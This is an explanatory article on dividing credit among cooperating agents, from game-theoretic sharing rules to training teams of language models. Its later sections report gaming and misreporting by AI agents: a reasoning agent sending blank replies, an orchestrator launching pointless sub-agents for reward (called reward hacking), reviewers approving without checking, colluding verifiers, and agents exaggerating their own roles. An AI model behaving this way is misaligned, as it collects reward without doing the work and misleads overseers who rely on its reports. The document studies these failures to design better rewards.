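1. Suppose the agents are at an equilibrium that produces *W*, while the best plan would produce *W*\*. Each agent could switch to its job in the best plan, and would then receive at least what it adds there.
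2. If the agents did all the jobs in the best plan on top of their current ones, the result would be at least *W*\*. With diminishing returns, the amounts they could each add by switching therefore come to at least *W*\* − *W* in total.
3. No agent wants to switch, so their current payments must total at least *W*\* − *W*.
4. Those payments total at most *W*. So *W* is at least *W*\* − *W*, which makes it at least half of *W*\*.

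Equal division can come close to this limit. Suppose ten agents can go to one site worth 10 or to nine others worth slightly less than 1 each. All ten stay at the first site, where each gets 1, and the team produces 10 out of a possible total of just under 19. Giving every agent the full value of its site breaks the condition on total rewards, and the loss then has no limit.

Gairing asked whether a different way of reducing each agent's share could do better. In his covering games, as in the running example, a site yields its full value if at least one agent is present. An agent's share depends only on the site's value and the number of agents there. The best formula guarantees 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best result, and Gairing proved that no other formula of this kind can guarantee more. It gives a lone agent the full value, each of two agents 41.8% of it and each of three agents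 25.4%. Two or three agents therefore get less than they would under equal division, and some of the value is not distributed.

Even these shares give no agent a reason to move in the running example, because each of the three agents at A receives 3.05, just above the 3 points at B. The formula improves the worst case over all such games, but not necessarily every game.

The loss also depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose all the agents can reach the same sites, and $W_r(k)$ is what site $r$ yields with $k$ agents. Marden and Roughgarden prove that under equal division (which is the Shapley value for interchangeable agents) every equilibrium achieves at least

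$$\frac{1}{1 + \max_{r,\,k \le m \le n}\left(\dfrac{W_r(k)}{W_r(m)} - \dfrac{k}{m}\right)}$$

of the best result. For three agents at sites where one is enough, this gives 60%. If a site's yield grows with the square root of the number of agents, the guarantee is 80% for a team of any size. It approaches 100% as the yield becomes proportional to the number of agents, because an extra agent then adds about as much as it is paid.

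A designer could also accept the loss and add more agents. Marden and Roughgarden's formula for larger teams implies that if one agent is enough at each site, doubling the number of agents guarantees at least two thirds of the original team's best possible result. With square-root yields, the doubled team at least matches that best result.

### When Shapley shares beat difference rewards

In the running example, difference rewards get one agent to move to B and Shapley shares don't. Marden and Roughgarden give a case where the Shapley value does better. There are two agents and three sites:

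- The first agent can reach sites 1 and 2, and the second can reach sites 2 and 3.
- Sites 1 and 2 each yield 1 with one agent and 1.41 with two.
- Site 3 yields 0.41 with one agent.

The best plan puts the first agent at site 1 and the second at site 2, for a total of 2. Suppose instead that they start at sites 2 and 3, for a total of 1.41. Under difference rewards, the second agent gets 0.41 at site 3 and would get the same at site 2. The first agent gets 1 at site 2 and would get the same at site 1. Both are therefore indifferent to moving, but slightly higher values at sites 2 and 3 would give each of them a reason to stay.

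Under the Shapley value, the second agent would get half of 1.41 at site 2, or 0.71, so it moves there. This also cuts the first agent's share to 0.71, so the first agent leaves for site 1, where it gets 1. Giving the newcomer more reward than it adds attracts it to an occupied site, which is also how crowding starts. The move helps in this case because the agent it displaces can get more reward at another site.

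The Shapley value also keeps coming up in this research because it guarantees an equilibrium in which each agent sticks to one action. Without such an equilibrium, agents may go on switching between actions forever. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing* (2014) reports Marden and Wierman's result that a budget-balanced rule can guarantee one for every possible set of site values and available actions only if the rule is a version of the Shapley value. The versions differ in the weight they give each agent. With weights of 3 and 1, the pair at the two-agent site would receive 7.5 and 2.5. Difference rewards also guarantee an equilibrium, but they don't keep the budget balanced.

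That guarantee can fail when agents have private costs and the designer has a fixed budget, as Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026) show in *Compensation Design*. They study platforms that pay people for contributions such as videos or datasets. Each person decides whether to take part, and the platform doesn't know what taking part costs them. If the platform divides its budget in proportion to Shapley values, there may be no equilibrium, even when returns diminish and costs are small compared with the budget.

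If it pays in proportion to what each participant adds, there always is one. Let $v$ be the value of the current group, $v'$ its value once a newcomer with cost $c$ has joined, and $B$ the budget. Joining is worthwhile when the payment exceeds the cost:

$$B\,\frac{v'-v}{v'} > c, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad v'\left(1-\frac{c}{B}\right) > v$$

Let a group's score be its value multiplied by $1-c/B$ once for each member. By the inequality, the score rises whenever someone joins for gain, and the same calculation in reverse shows that it rises whenever someone leaves for gain. There are finitely many groups, so the changes must stop.

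If no participant's cost is more than a tenth of the budget, every equilibrium under this rule achieves at least 47% of the best result the budget could buy. This guarantee approaches 50% as individual costs shrink, and no fixed rule that doesn't depend on costs can guarantee more. The failure of Shapley payments may matter less for learning agents. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that Shapley payments also achieve about half of the best result if the participants learn well enough that none would have done better on average by sticking to a single choice.

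### Unequal credit for equal work

Scientists choosing projects face much the same problem as the agents at A and B. *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects* (Carmon, Fosli and Gruver, 2018) describes a model by Kleinberg and Oren in which each researcher picks one project from a set that differ in importance and chance of success. Everyone who succeeds at a project shares the credit equally. Too many researchers then choose the prominent projects, and the loss can be nearly half of the best possible result.

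Kleinberg and Oren found that a community can sometimes correct this by giving out credit unfairly, for example by exaggerating the importance of a neglected project. If an agent earned 4.5 points at B instead of 3, one of the three agents at A would leave its share of 4 and move to B. The team would produce 15 points, though the designer would give out 16.5.

The other way is to give some agents more credit than others for the same success. Suppose the three agents have weights of 100, 10 and 1, and each site's value is divided in proportion to the weights of the agents there. With all three at A, they receive 10.8, 1.1 and 0.1 points. The second agent gains by going to B, where it gets 3. The third then gains by moving to B too, where it gets 0.27 instead of the 0.12 it would get at A. The team produces 15 points and the agents receive exactly 15, so the rule prevents crowding and preserves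 budget balance. But it gives up symmetry, since the agents are equally able and one receives 12 while another receives 0.27.

If all researchers are equally likely to succeed at any given project, weights that fall off steeply enough make every equilibrium optimal. When abilities vary more, no such adjustment is enough in some cases. Someone also has to set the weights centrally, which would be a serious objection in a scientific community but not in a training run, where the designer already sets the rewards.

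Unequal shares can also help when researchers work on the same risky project and can't see each other's effort. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (Wu, 2023) shows that they can reach the efficient level of effort if whoever makes the breakthrough gets a different share from everyone else. If the rule can't depend on who made the breakthrough, it is enough to base the shares on each researcher's effort at that moment.

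Carmon and colleagues propose a correction that treats everyone alike. Each researcher still gets an equal share, minus a penalty proportional to what the others on the project would have achieved without that researcher. The penalty is meant to represent the pain of being scooped. With a penalty of 10%, each of three agents at A gets 4 minus a tenth of 12, or 2.8, so one of them prefers B. The table compares the rules and shows the total reward the agents receive in the arrangement they end up in.

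| Rule | Each of three agents at A | An agent that moves to B | Team's result | Total paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full proximity reward | 12 | 3 | 12 | 36 |
| Equal division or Shapley value | 4 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Gairing's shares | 3.05 | 3 | 12 | 9.1 |
| Equal division with a 10% penalty | 2.8 | 3 | 15 | 12.6 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 3 | 15 | 3 |

For equally able researchers, a suitable penalty raises the guarantee from about 50% of the best result to more than two thirds. Carmon and colleagues also ran simulations in which 50 researchers learned which of 100 projects to choose. With equally able researchers, the penalty improved the average outcome by over 10% and brought it close to the best possible. It also helped when their abilities differed, although the theory doesn't guarantee an improvement there. The size of the penalty matters, since 8% would have left all three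 agents at A.

### Fair credit and reused work

Fair credit can encourage other bad choices besides crowding. Doron-Arad and Mossel consider someone who can produce the same thing in several ways, such as a programmer who can write a new component or use an existing one. Suppose an agent's own version would be worth 1 to the team, and a teammate's existing version is worth 100. The Shapley value gives the agent 1 point if it writes its own, but nothing if it uses the teammate's, because it added nothing to that version and the teammate gets all 100 points. The agent therefore writes its own version, which is worth a hundredth as much to the team.

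The Shapley value shares this problem with any rule that distributes the whole result, gives nothing to agents that could not have contributed, and never gives extra credit when overlapping contributions are considered together. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that such a rule can depend only on what each group contributed to the version chosen, so the alternatives do not affect credit, and the loss can be arbitrarily large.

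A cruder rule solves the problem by dividing the result equally among everyone who could have contributed to at least one of the possible versions. The agent then gets 50 for using the teammate's version and 0.5 for writing its own, so it makes the right choice. The rule works because each agent's share is a fixed fraction of the team's result. This makes it close to a divided team reward, and it likewise encourages free-riding if the work takes effort.

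A difference reward can handle the same case if the designer chooses the default well. If the default is that the agent writes its own version, using the teammate's version earns the agent 100 − 1 = 99 points. The agent then gets credit for a good decision that counted as no contribution under the Shapley value.

### Agents that appear as several

Any rule that bases shares on the number of agents gives an agent a reason to register under more than one name. When three agents at A divide the 12 points equally, each gets 4. If one registers under two names, there are four shares of 3, and it collects two, for a total of 6. With nine names, it would collect about 9.8. The Shapley value gives the same amounts because it treats the copies as additional agents that could each have done the job.

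Difference rewards resist copying when one agent is enough. An agent alone at A receives 12, but if it adds a working copy, both receive 0 because the team could spare either one. When every participant is necessary, difference rewards are more vulnerable than the Shapley value to an agent that uses extra names. Suppose a delivery worth 12 needs a loader, a packer and a driver. Each receives 12 under difference rewards, or 4 under the Shapley value. If the packer splits its job between two names, both are necessary, so its total rises to 24 under difference rewards, but only to 6 under the Shapley value.

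In most training runs the designer fixes the number of agents, so agents can't do this. The problem arises when agents can launch other agents, or when outsiders can register their own.

In 2009, the US defence research agency DARPA placed ten red weather balloons around the country and challenged teams to find them. The winning team, from MIT, promised $2,000 to whoever found a balloon, $1,000 to the person who had recruited the finder, $500 to that person's recruiter, and so on. Babaioff, Dobzinski and colleagues (2011) explain in *On Bitcoin and Red Balloons* why the team had to pay recruiters. Each new searcher competes with the people already searching nearby, so those people would do better not to recruit anyone unless they were rewarded for it. The payments credited people who had helped from far away, which a proximity reward would not have done.

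But a finder could first recruit a fake person and report the balloon under that name. The finder would then collect $2,000 for finding the balloon and $1,000 for recruiting the fake person, and the real recruiter's payment would fall from $1,000 to $500. With enough fake names, the finder would get almost $4,000 and the real recruiter almost nothing.

Babaioff and colleagues designed payments that remove the incentive to do this. Their main example is Bitcoin, where computers that have received a transaction compete to confirm it and collect a fee, which gives them a reason not to pass it on. The scheme sets a maximum length for a chain of recruits and pays nothing for longer chains. Everyone in the winning chain gets a small fixed payment. The winner also gets the prize and an additional small payment for each unused place in the chain.

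Suppose the maximum is 5, the prize is 1 and the small payment is 0.2. A winner in third place gets 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. If the winner adds a fake name, the real name gets 0.2 and the fake one, in fourth place, gets 1.4. The total is still 1.6, so the winner gains nothing by adding it. The organiser pays 2 however long the chain is.

A recruiter who adds a fake name gains 0.2 if one of their recruits wins. But the fake name takes up a place in the chain, so the last layer of recruits is too far down to be paid and has no reason to take part. If everyone recruits three people, that layer is about two thirds of the recruiter's network. With enough competition from other networks, losing those recruits reduces the recruiter's expected reward by more than the fake name adds.

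Babaioff and colleagues combined two versions of the scheme and proved that the combination works with 14 or more starting participants, with expected payments of at most three times the prize. The proof assumes that participants rule out bad strategies step by step and expect others to do the same. Once chains can be three or more people long, no scheme can make honest recruiting the best choice regardless of what others do. The model also assumes that fake names don't increase the chance of winning, because confirming a transaction takes computing power, a safeguard that equal division at site A lacks.

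### The cost of Shapley values in training

Several learning algorithms use Shapley values to assign credit in a team. The main difficulty is computation, because an exact calculation needs the result of every possible group of agents. There are 8 possible groups for three agents, 1,024 for ten and more than a billion for thirty. A difference reward needs only one extra result per agent.

The usual shortcut is to sample random orders, adding the agents one at a time and recording how much the result rises with each. One order gives an estimate for every agent. The estimates always add up to the team's actual result, so sampling preserves budget balance, but the individual shares can be very noisy. Suppose thirty agents are at a site where one is enough. Each agent's true share is a thirtieth of the value, but in any one order the first agent added gets all of it. After 100 orders, which take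 3,000 simulations, an agent's estimated share is typically off by about half its true value. Reducing the error to a tenth of the true value takes about 2,900 orders, or 87,000 simulations, to divide a single result.

A trained network can replace the simulations by predicting what each group would achieve, but most of those groups never occur in training. If the thirty agents always work together, the training data contain no direct evidence of what any five would achieve alone, just as the 90 joint episodes were not enough to determine how much *i* and *j* each contributed.

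The effect of the shares also depends on how the algorithm uses them. Adding them up undoes the division, as with any split reward. Training each agent to increase its own share gives the agents the same reason to stay at A as they have under equal division. TAR²'s gains in simulated football are evidence that dividing a team reward can help learning, but not that the shares have to be Shapley values.

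## Reinforcement learning for teams of language models

In a team of language models, an agent is present if it wrote part of the conversation that led to an answer. A planner might outline an approach, a solver carry it out and a reviewer check the result. A program then gives the final answer a single score, often 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and training uses the full score as every agent's reward. This team reward is presence credit, because a planner that wrote nothing useful gets the same score as the solver that did the work.

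Language model agents can't physically move towards a success, so crowding matters only in systems that can launch extra agents. Free-riding and undeserved credit can occur in any team of language models.

Most published training methods start from the team's result. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) compares 21 systems and methods, all of which use that result as a direct signal. They differ in what they add to it. MAPoRL simply passes the result on to every agent, Dr. MAS rescales it separately for each one, and SHARP estimates Shapley values. A second survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), covers 56 methods for assigning credit in language-model training up to July 2026, only four of which deal with several agents.

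### One batch under GRPO

Many of these systems use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. For each question, the team makes several attempts, and GRPO compares each attempt's score with the group's average:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Here $R_j$ is the score of attempt $j$, and $A_j$ is its advantage. Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The group average replaces a critic, so there is no second network to train. If every attempt gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

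In this invented batch, a planner, a solver and a reviewer make four attempts at one question. Three are right, so the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

| Attempt | What the reviewer did | Score | Advantage for all three agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Found a real error, which the solver fixed | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | Wrote "Looks good" without checking | 1 | +0.58 |
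| 3 | Wrote "Looks good" without checking | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | Found a real error, which the solver ignored | 0 | −1.73 |

Training reinforces "Looks good" twice, although the reviewer did nothing in those attempts. The largest penalty falls on the fourth attempt, where the reviewer did its job. After this batch, the reviewer is more likely to approve without checking.

Luck of this kind cancels out over many batches, because an idle message also gets a penalty whenever its team does worse than average. Suppose the team is right 80% of the time when the reviewer works and 70% when it doesn't, and the reviewer works in half the attempts. Working then has an average advantage of about +0.12 and idling about −0.12, so training favours working in the long run. But the advantage of a single attempt typically varies by about 1, so it takes roughly 300 attempts to distinguish the difference from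 chance.

If the reviewer's work makes no difference to the score, both averages are zero and the reward gives the reviewer no reason to keep working. A broadcast reward therefore has perfect alignment and poor learnability, like any team reward that each agent receives in full. It doesn't favour idleness by itself, but a small bias from another source can push the reviewer towards it.

Long conversations make learning even harder, because GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Zhang cites a software-engineering setup where agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If the task fails because of one wrong command on the third turn, dozens of correct actions after it get the same penalty.

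### A reasoning agent that sent blank replies

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found lazy agents in ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns to solve maths problems. A meta-thinking agent plans and monitors progress, while a reasoning agent does the calculations. ReMA gives every turn the same advantage, based on the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often sent blank replies or just summarised what the other agent had written.

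The researchers measured this by blocking the model's attention to one message and checking how much its predicted probabilities for the next message changed. A small change means the message had little influence. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew. This is good evidence that training caused the laziness. However, the measure captures influence rather than usefulness, so a misleading message would also score highly.

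The effect on accuracy is less clear. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the pair scored 75.0% before training and 74.4% after it, a difference of three problems. Adding a prompt that discouraged trivial replies raised the score to 75.6%, a gain of six problems. A comparison with a single agent is more informative. With a 7-billion-parameter model, ReMA averaged 52.0% over seven maths benchmarks, while one agent trained with GRPO averaged 55.1%.

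Zhang and colleagues attribute the laziness to a step in ReMA that divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns, so that long conversations don't dominate training. With an advantage of +1, each turn of a two-turn conversation contributes 0.5, while each turn of a five-turn conversation contributes 0.2. Early in training, conversations with a lazy agent were shorter, so lazy replies in successful attempts were reinforced more strongly.

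This explanation is incomplete, because the division also strengthens the penalty for short failures. With an advantage of −1, each turn gets −0.5 in the short conversation and −0.2 in the long one. The paper's claim that short failures get the smaller penalty contradicts its own formula. If short and long conversations succeed equally often, the stronger reinforcement for short successes and the stronger penalties for short failures cancel on average.

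The proposed remedy, Dr. MAMR, nevertheless improved when it dropped the division. It also rewards each message by its estimated influence on the next message, averaged over similar messages from different attempts, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier replies and start again. The agent earns a reward for restarting if removing those replies makes a right final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

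The table averages four of the benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| ReMA | 41.0% |
| Dr. MAMR | 50.0% |
| Dr. MAMR with the division by turns | 45.0% |
| Dr. MAMR without the influence reward | 43.6% |
| Dr. MAMR without restarts | 47.2% |

Dr. MAMR averaged 58.4% across all seven benchmarks, 3.4 points more than the single agent. With a 14-billion-parameter model, its lead was 4.4 points, but the single agent did slightly better on two benchmarks. Some of the largest gains came from very small tests. For instance, the larger model's score on a competition set of 30 problems rose from 16.7% to 26.7%, or from five problems to eight.

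ReMA's agents share the same network weights and differ only in their prompts. Shared weights and role labels fixed the lazy agent problem in the value-decomposition experiments, but ReMA has both and one of its agents still became lazy. A gap in skill is a less likely cause here than in the football example, because the same network writes both the plans and the blank replies. Training can still make a blank reply the usual response to one of the two prompts.

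### Scoring the answer without one agent

A difference reward would give an idle agent nothing on average. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, apply this idea to a Thinker that writes reasoning and a Solver that uses it to answer a question. Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer alone, and the Thinker's basic credit is the team's score minus the Solver's solo score.

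If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the Thinker gets +1 when only the team is right, −1 when only the Solver alone is right, and 0 otherwise. The credit is still noisy because the Solver's two answers are separate samples. If the Thinker contributes nothing and the Solver is right 70% of the time either way, the Thinker still gets +1 in 21% of attempts and −1 in another 21%, which cancel on average. The team can't produce an answer without the Solver, so the Solver's reward combines the team and solo scores instead.

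Li and colleagues compared CCPO with a shared reward on four models and up to five maths benchmarks. With GRPO, CCPO beat the shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons. On MATH500 it improved all four models, but only by 1.0 to 2.2 points. Results varied more on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where a Llama model rose from 25% to 35% and a Qwen model fell from 57.5% to 45%. Each result comes from a single run, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

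The evidence for CCPO was weaker with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that adjusts whole messages rather than separate tokens. CCPO beat the shared reward in four comparisons, lost in three and tied in three. Li and colleagues suggest that the shared reward remains competitive when the Solver can answer many questions without help. The Thinker then has little to contribute, so measuring its contribution accurately makes little difference.

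They also removed the Thinker from three trained teams. Accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the Solver had been using the Thinker's text. The same test on teams trained with a shared reward would show whether CCPO had made the Thinker more useful.

### Credit for changing what later agents write

CCPO has to score an extra answer, and its way of removing an agent doesn't extend easily to longer chains. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for teams that act in a fixed order. An agent's credit is the team's expected score given what the agent wrote, minus the expected score just before it wrote. The earlier agents' work appears in both terms and cancels, leaving the agent's own effect on the score plus its effect on what later agents write.

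COSAC estimates this without scoring any extra answers:

1. The team makes a batch of attempts, and a program scores each one.
2. A ridge regression, like the one behind adjusted plus-minus, estimates how each agent's choices relate to the score. For coding tasks, the program first sorts each agent's messages into groups with similar meanings.
3. The later agents write new continuations, some following the agent's actual message and others following messages it might have written instead.
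4. The regression predicts the scores of these continuations.

Suppose a planner proposes a simple or a complicated design with equal probability. The regression estimates that the simple design adds 0.1 to the score, while clean code adds 0.6 and messy code adds 0.2. The coder writes clean code 90% of the time after the simple design and 50% of the time after the complicated one. The expected scores are then 0.66 and 0.40, which average 0.53. The planner gets 0.13 credit for the simple design, of which 0.05 comes from the design itself and 0.08 from its effect on the coder.

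The basic regression adds up separate contributions, so it can miss cases where one agent's work matters only in combination with another's. A reviewer's comment, for instance, may be useless unless the next agent acts on it. Deshmukh and colleagues tested this with a game in which two agents score only if their choices match in a certain way. The basic regression explained 18% of the variation in new scores, and adding terms for pairs of choices raised this to 64%. The number of these terms grows quickly with team size.

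In simulated teams, COSAC helped more as the number of agents grew. The researchers measured regret, the shortfall from the best possible result. With two agents, regret was slightly lower with the shared reward (0.116) than with COSAC (0.125), and with four the two were about level. With ten agents, COSAC's regret was 18% lower than the shared reward's.

They then trained a team of four small language models (a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer) to write code, using the share of unit tests that the final program passed as the reward. Averaged over training, the team scored 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with the shared reward, a 61% reduction in regret. But one of the ten tasks produced 81% of the gain, and without it regret fell by only 24%. COSAC did better on four tasks, worse on four and the same on two. In 22 of 30 paired runs, both methods reached the same final score.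 COSAC may therefore speed up learning, but these results are little evidence that it leads to better programs.

### Paying for sub-agents

The teams described so far have a fixed number of members. In an agent swarm, an orchestrator splits up a task and launches as many sub-agents as it chooses. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot, explains how the company trained its Kimi models to do this. Whether the final answer is right doesn't show which sub-agents did good work, so Moonshot avoids dividing the credit by training only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are earlier versions of the model that are not updated, and their replies are treated as part of the environment.

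The orchestrator can fall into a habit of doing everything itself, so Moonshot added a reward for launching sub-agents:

$$r = r_{\text{result}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{launch}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

The launch reward encourages the orchestrator to create sub-agents with nothing useful to do. If each launch earned 0.1 and a right answer earned 1, launching ten pointless sub-agents would earn as much as a right answer. The Kimi Team call this spurious parallelism and describe it as reward hacking, which means collecting reward without doing what the designer intended.

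Moonshot corrected for it by adding the finish reward, which depends on how many sub-agents complete their tasks. This helps against impossible or meaningless assignments, but an orchestrator could still collect the reward by handing out trivial ones. Reducing both weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, to zero during training is a more reliable correction, because by the end the orchestrator is rewarded only for the result.

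Moonshot also limits critical steps, a measure of how long a task takes when sub-agents work in parallel. For each stage, the measure adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes one step and three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 31. Splitting the longest job into two halves of 15 steps cuts this to 16. Adding seven useless sub-agents that take 5 steps each leaves the total unchanged, so the measure doesn't reward launching them or penalise the wasted computation.

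It is hard to tell how many useless sub-agents the launch reward produced. Zhang points out that Moonshot has not published enough data or ablations (runs with one component removed) for others to reproduce the training. Moonshot reports that the swarm was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent on broad searches and raised accuracy, measured by F1, from 72.8% to 79.0%. Because that comparison tests the whole system, it doesn't isolate the effect of the corrections.

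*SwarmBench* (2026) hints that running more sub-agents doesn't always save more time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once of any model tested, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Moonshot's help page *K2.6 Agent Swarm* describes the same kind of three-part reward for the next version of Kimi and calls the problem "fake parallelism". *E³-Orch* (2026) also trains only the orchestrator, but corrects the problem more directly by subtracting execution cost from the orchestrator's reward.

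Freezing the sub-agents prevents them from improving. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared freezing with training all the agents on a broadcast reward and with their own method, LEAD-RL. They used BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. All three versions started from the same model and used the same training data. A separate language model rated each sub-agent's report as helpful, harmful or neutral.

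| Version | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Only the orchestrator trained | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| Everyone trained, broadcast reward | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
| LEAD-RL | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

The broadcast reward made the sub-agents less helpful than they were before training. This is some of the most direct evidence against presence credit in language-model teams, although accuracy differed by only a few points. Freezing the sub-agents avoided the drop in helpful reports but didn't improve accuracy.

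LEAD-RL changes when a sub-agent receives the team's advantage, so that a helpful report never gets a negative advantage and a harmful one never gets a positive one. In the invented batch, a harmful report would get 0 instead of +0.58 when the team was right, and a helpful report would get 0 instead of −1.73 when the team was wrong. The final answer still determines the team's reward, so a helpful report from a failed attempt avoids a penalty but doesn't earn a bonus.

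Neutral reports still get the full broadcast advantage, even if they duplicate other work or find nothing. About 59% of the final LEAD-RL model's reports were neutral. A sub-agent that adds nothing therefore receives presence credit whenever its team beats the average. The method mainly stops training from reinforcing misleading reports and from discouraging useful ones.

The improvement in helpful reports also calls for some caution, because the same judging instructions produced both the training labels and the later counts. The decline under the broadcast reward doesn't have this problem, since that version never trained on the labels. The judge also needs the right answer, so the method suits questions with known answers better than open-ended research.

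### A reviewer that shares the team's reward

A reviewer has a conflict of interest if it earns a reward for approving work. If a team earns 1 point whenever its reviewer accepts a program, the author and the reviewer both earn the most when the reviewer accepts everything, and the reward then doesn't measure the quality of the work.

The coding team that Deshmukh and colleagues trained is safer, because unit tests determine the reward. A reviewer that approves a bug the tests will catch lowers its own reward along with everyone else's, so the shared reward gives it a reason to flag such bugs. The shared reward also discourages pointless objections, since a needless change could break a working program.

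But a shared reward can still teach an inexperienced reviewer to approve everything. Suppose 80% of drafts are right. A good reviewer that gets 50% of the wrong drafts fixed and spoils 5% of the right ones raises the team's success rate to 86%. A beginner that gets 20% of the wrong drafts fixed and spoils 10% of the right ones lowers it to 76%. The beginner would keep the rate at 80% by approving every draft, so it may learn to do that and never improve, like the weaker footballer.

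Tests also miss some faults. A reviewer that notices a security hole the tests don't cover earns no reward for reporting it, and fixing it might make a test fail, so the reviewer does gain by approving code with faults like this.

The published evidence on giving reviewers a shared reward is indirect, because these experiments don't change the reviewer's reward alone. The coding team did learn to pass most tests with a plain shared reward, which shows that a team can succeed when its reviewer is rewarded this way. However, the finalizer may have ignored the reviewer's comments.

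On the other hand, Zhang describes verifier collusion, in which a language model and a judge from the same family drift together until the judge's scores become uninformative. Most of the responses Zhang found can detect collusion but not prevent it. One exception, CriticLean, trains a critic against the formal proof checker Lean, whose verdict doesn't depend on another language model. Helpful reports from sub-agents also became less common under Wu and colleagues' broadcast reward. A reviewer's comments play a similar role to these reports, so helpful comments could also become less common.

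Some systems already reward each role by its own criteria, and Zhang lists MALT among them. The risk is that the criteria are incompatible. For instance, a reviewer that earns a point for every error it reports has a reason to report errors that don't exist.

Rewarding correct verdicts is better, but a reviewer that approves everything would still be correct 80% of the time in the example. The designer could give a correct verdict on a wrong draft four times the reward of one on a right draft. A reviewer that approves everything would then receive half the maximum reward, no more than if it tossed a coin. This requires the program to score the draft as well as the final version. The difference between the two scores would also roughly measure the review's contribution, though it would include the finalizer's own work.

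Li and colleagues tested a compromise called SEPO, in which the Thinker and Solver rate themselves and each other. An outside check gives the final answer +1 or −1, and the ratings can shift an agent's reward by at most 0.2, so a biased rating can't outweigh the result. An agent that exaggerates its own role gets a larger reward when the answer is right and a larger penalty when it is wrong, so it benefits from exaggerating if the team is usually right. The method allows subtracting the agent's average share over the group of attempts, which removes the gain from exaggerating by the same amount every time.

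On MATH500, one model scored 59.2% with SEPO and 57.8% with the shared reward, while another scored 87.0% with both. SEPO did better than the shared reward on some other benchmarks and worse on others.

### Shared weights, prompts and reruns

If the agents in a language-model team share weights, training one can make another worse even if the two never exchange a message. Separately trained robots don't have this problem. When GRPO penalises the reviewer in the fourth attempt for pointing out an error, the update also changes the solver, because both run on the same network. The solver may then become slightly less likely to correct its own mistakes.

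Adding the agents' rewards together cancels a difference in credit between them, but sharing weights does not. Each agent's advantage applies only to text it wrote under its own prompt, so the network can learn to work harder in one role without making the same change in the other.

Roles set by prompts are also easier to change than roles in most grid worlds. Prompting ReMA's agents to give non-trivial replies narrowed the gap in influence between them without changing the reward. But a role that exists only in a prompt may last for only one task. An orchestrator can launch a fact-checker for one question and three historians for the next, so the designer may not have a stable set of agents whose contributions can be compared over many episodes.

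The largest practical difference is how much computation a rerun takes. In a grid world, replaying an episode without one agent often takes a fraction of a second. According to Zhang, Moonshot reports that K2.5 can use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps on one task. Removing each sub-agent in turn would take 100 extra runs per attempt. With eight attempts per question, that is 800 extra runs and up to 1.2 million steps. Most academic experiments on training these teams use 10 to 100 steps per run, so methods that are practical at that scale may take too much computation for a large swarm.

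Reruns are also less exact. According to Zhang's survey of credit assignment, giving a model the same text again may not restore the internal state it had when it first continued that text. Web pages and files may have changed too, which adds noise to the measured credit, as unrepeated random events did in the wildfire simulation. A designer can estimate this noise by repeating a run several times with nothing removed, but each repetition takes more compute.

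Leaving out sub-agents one at a time also doesn't show whether the orchestrator should have launched a team at all. If it always launches ten sub-agents for a certain kind of question, the designer has to make it try smaller teams occasionally, and each trial takes another full run.
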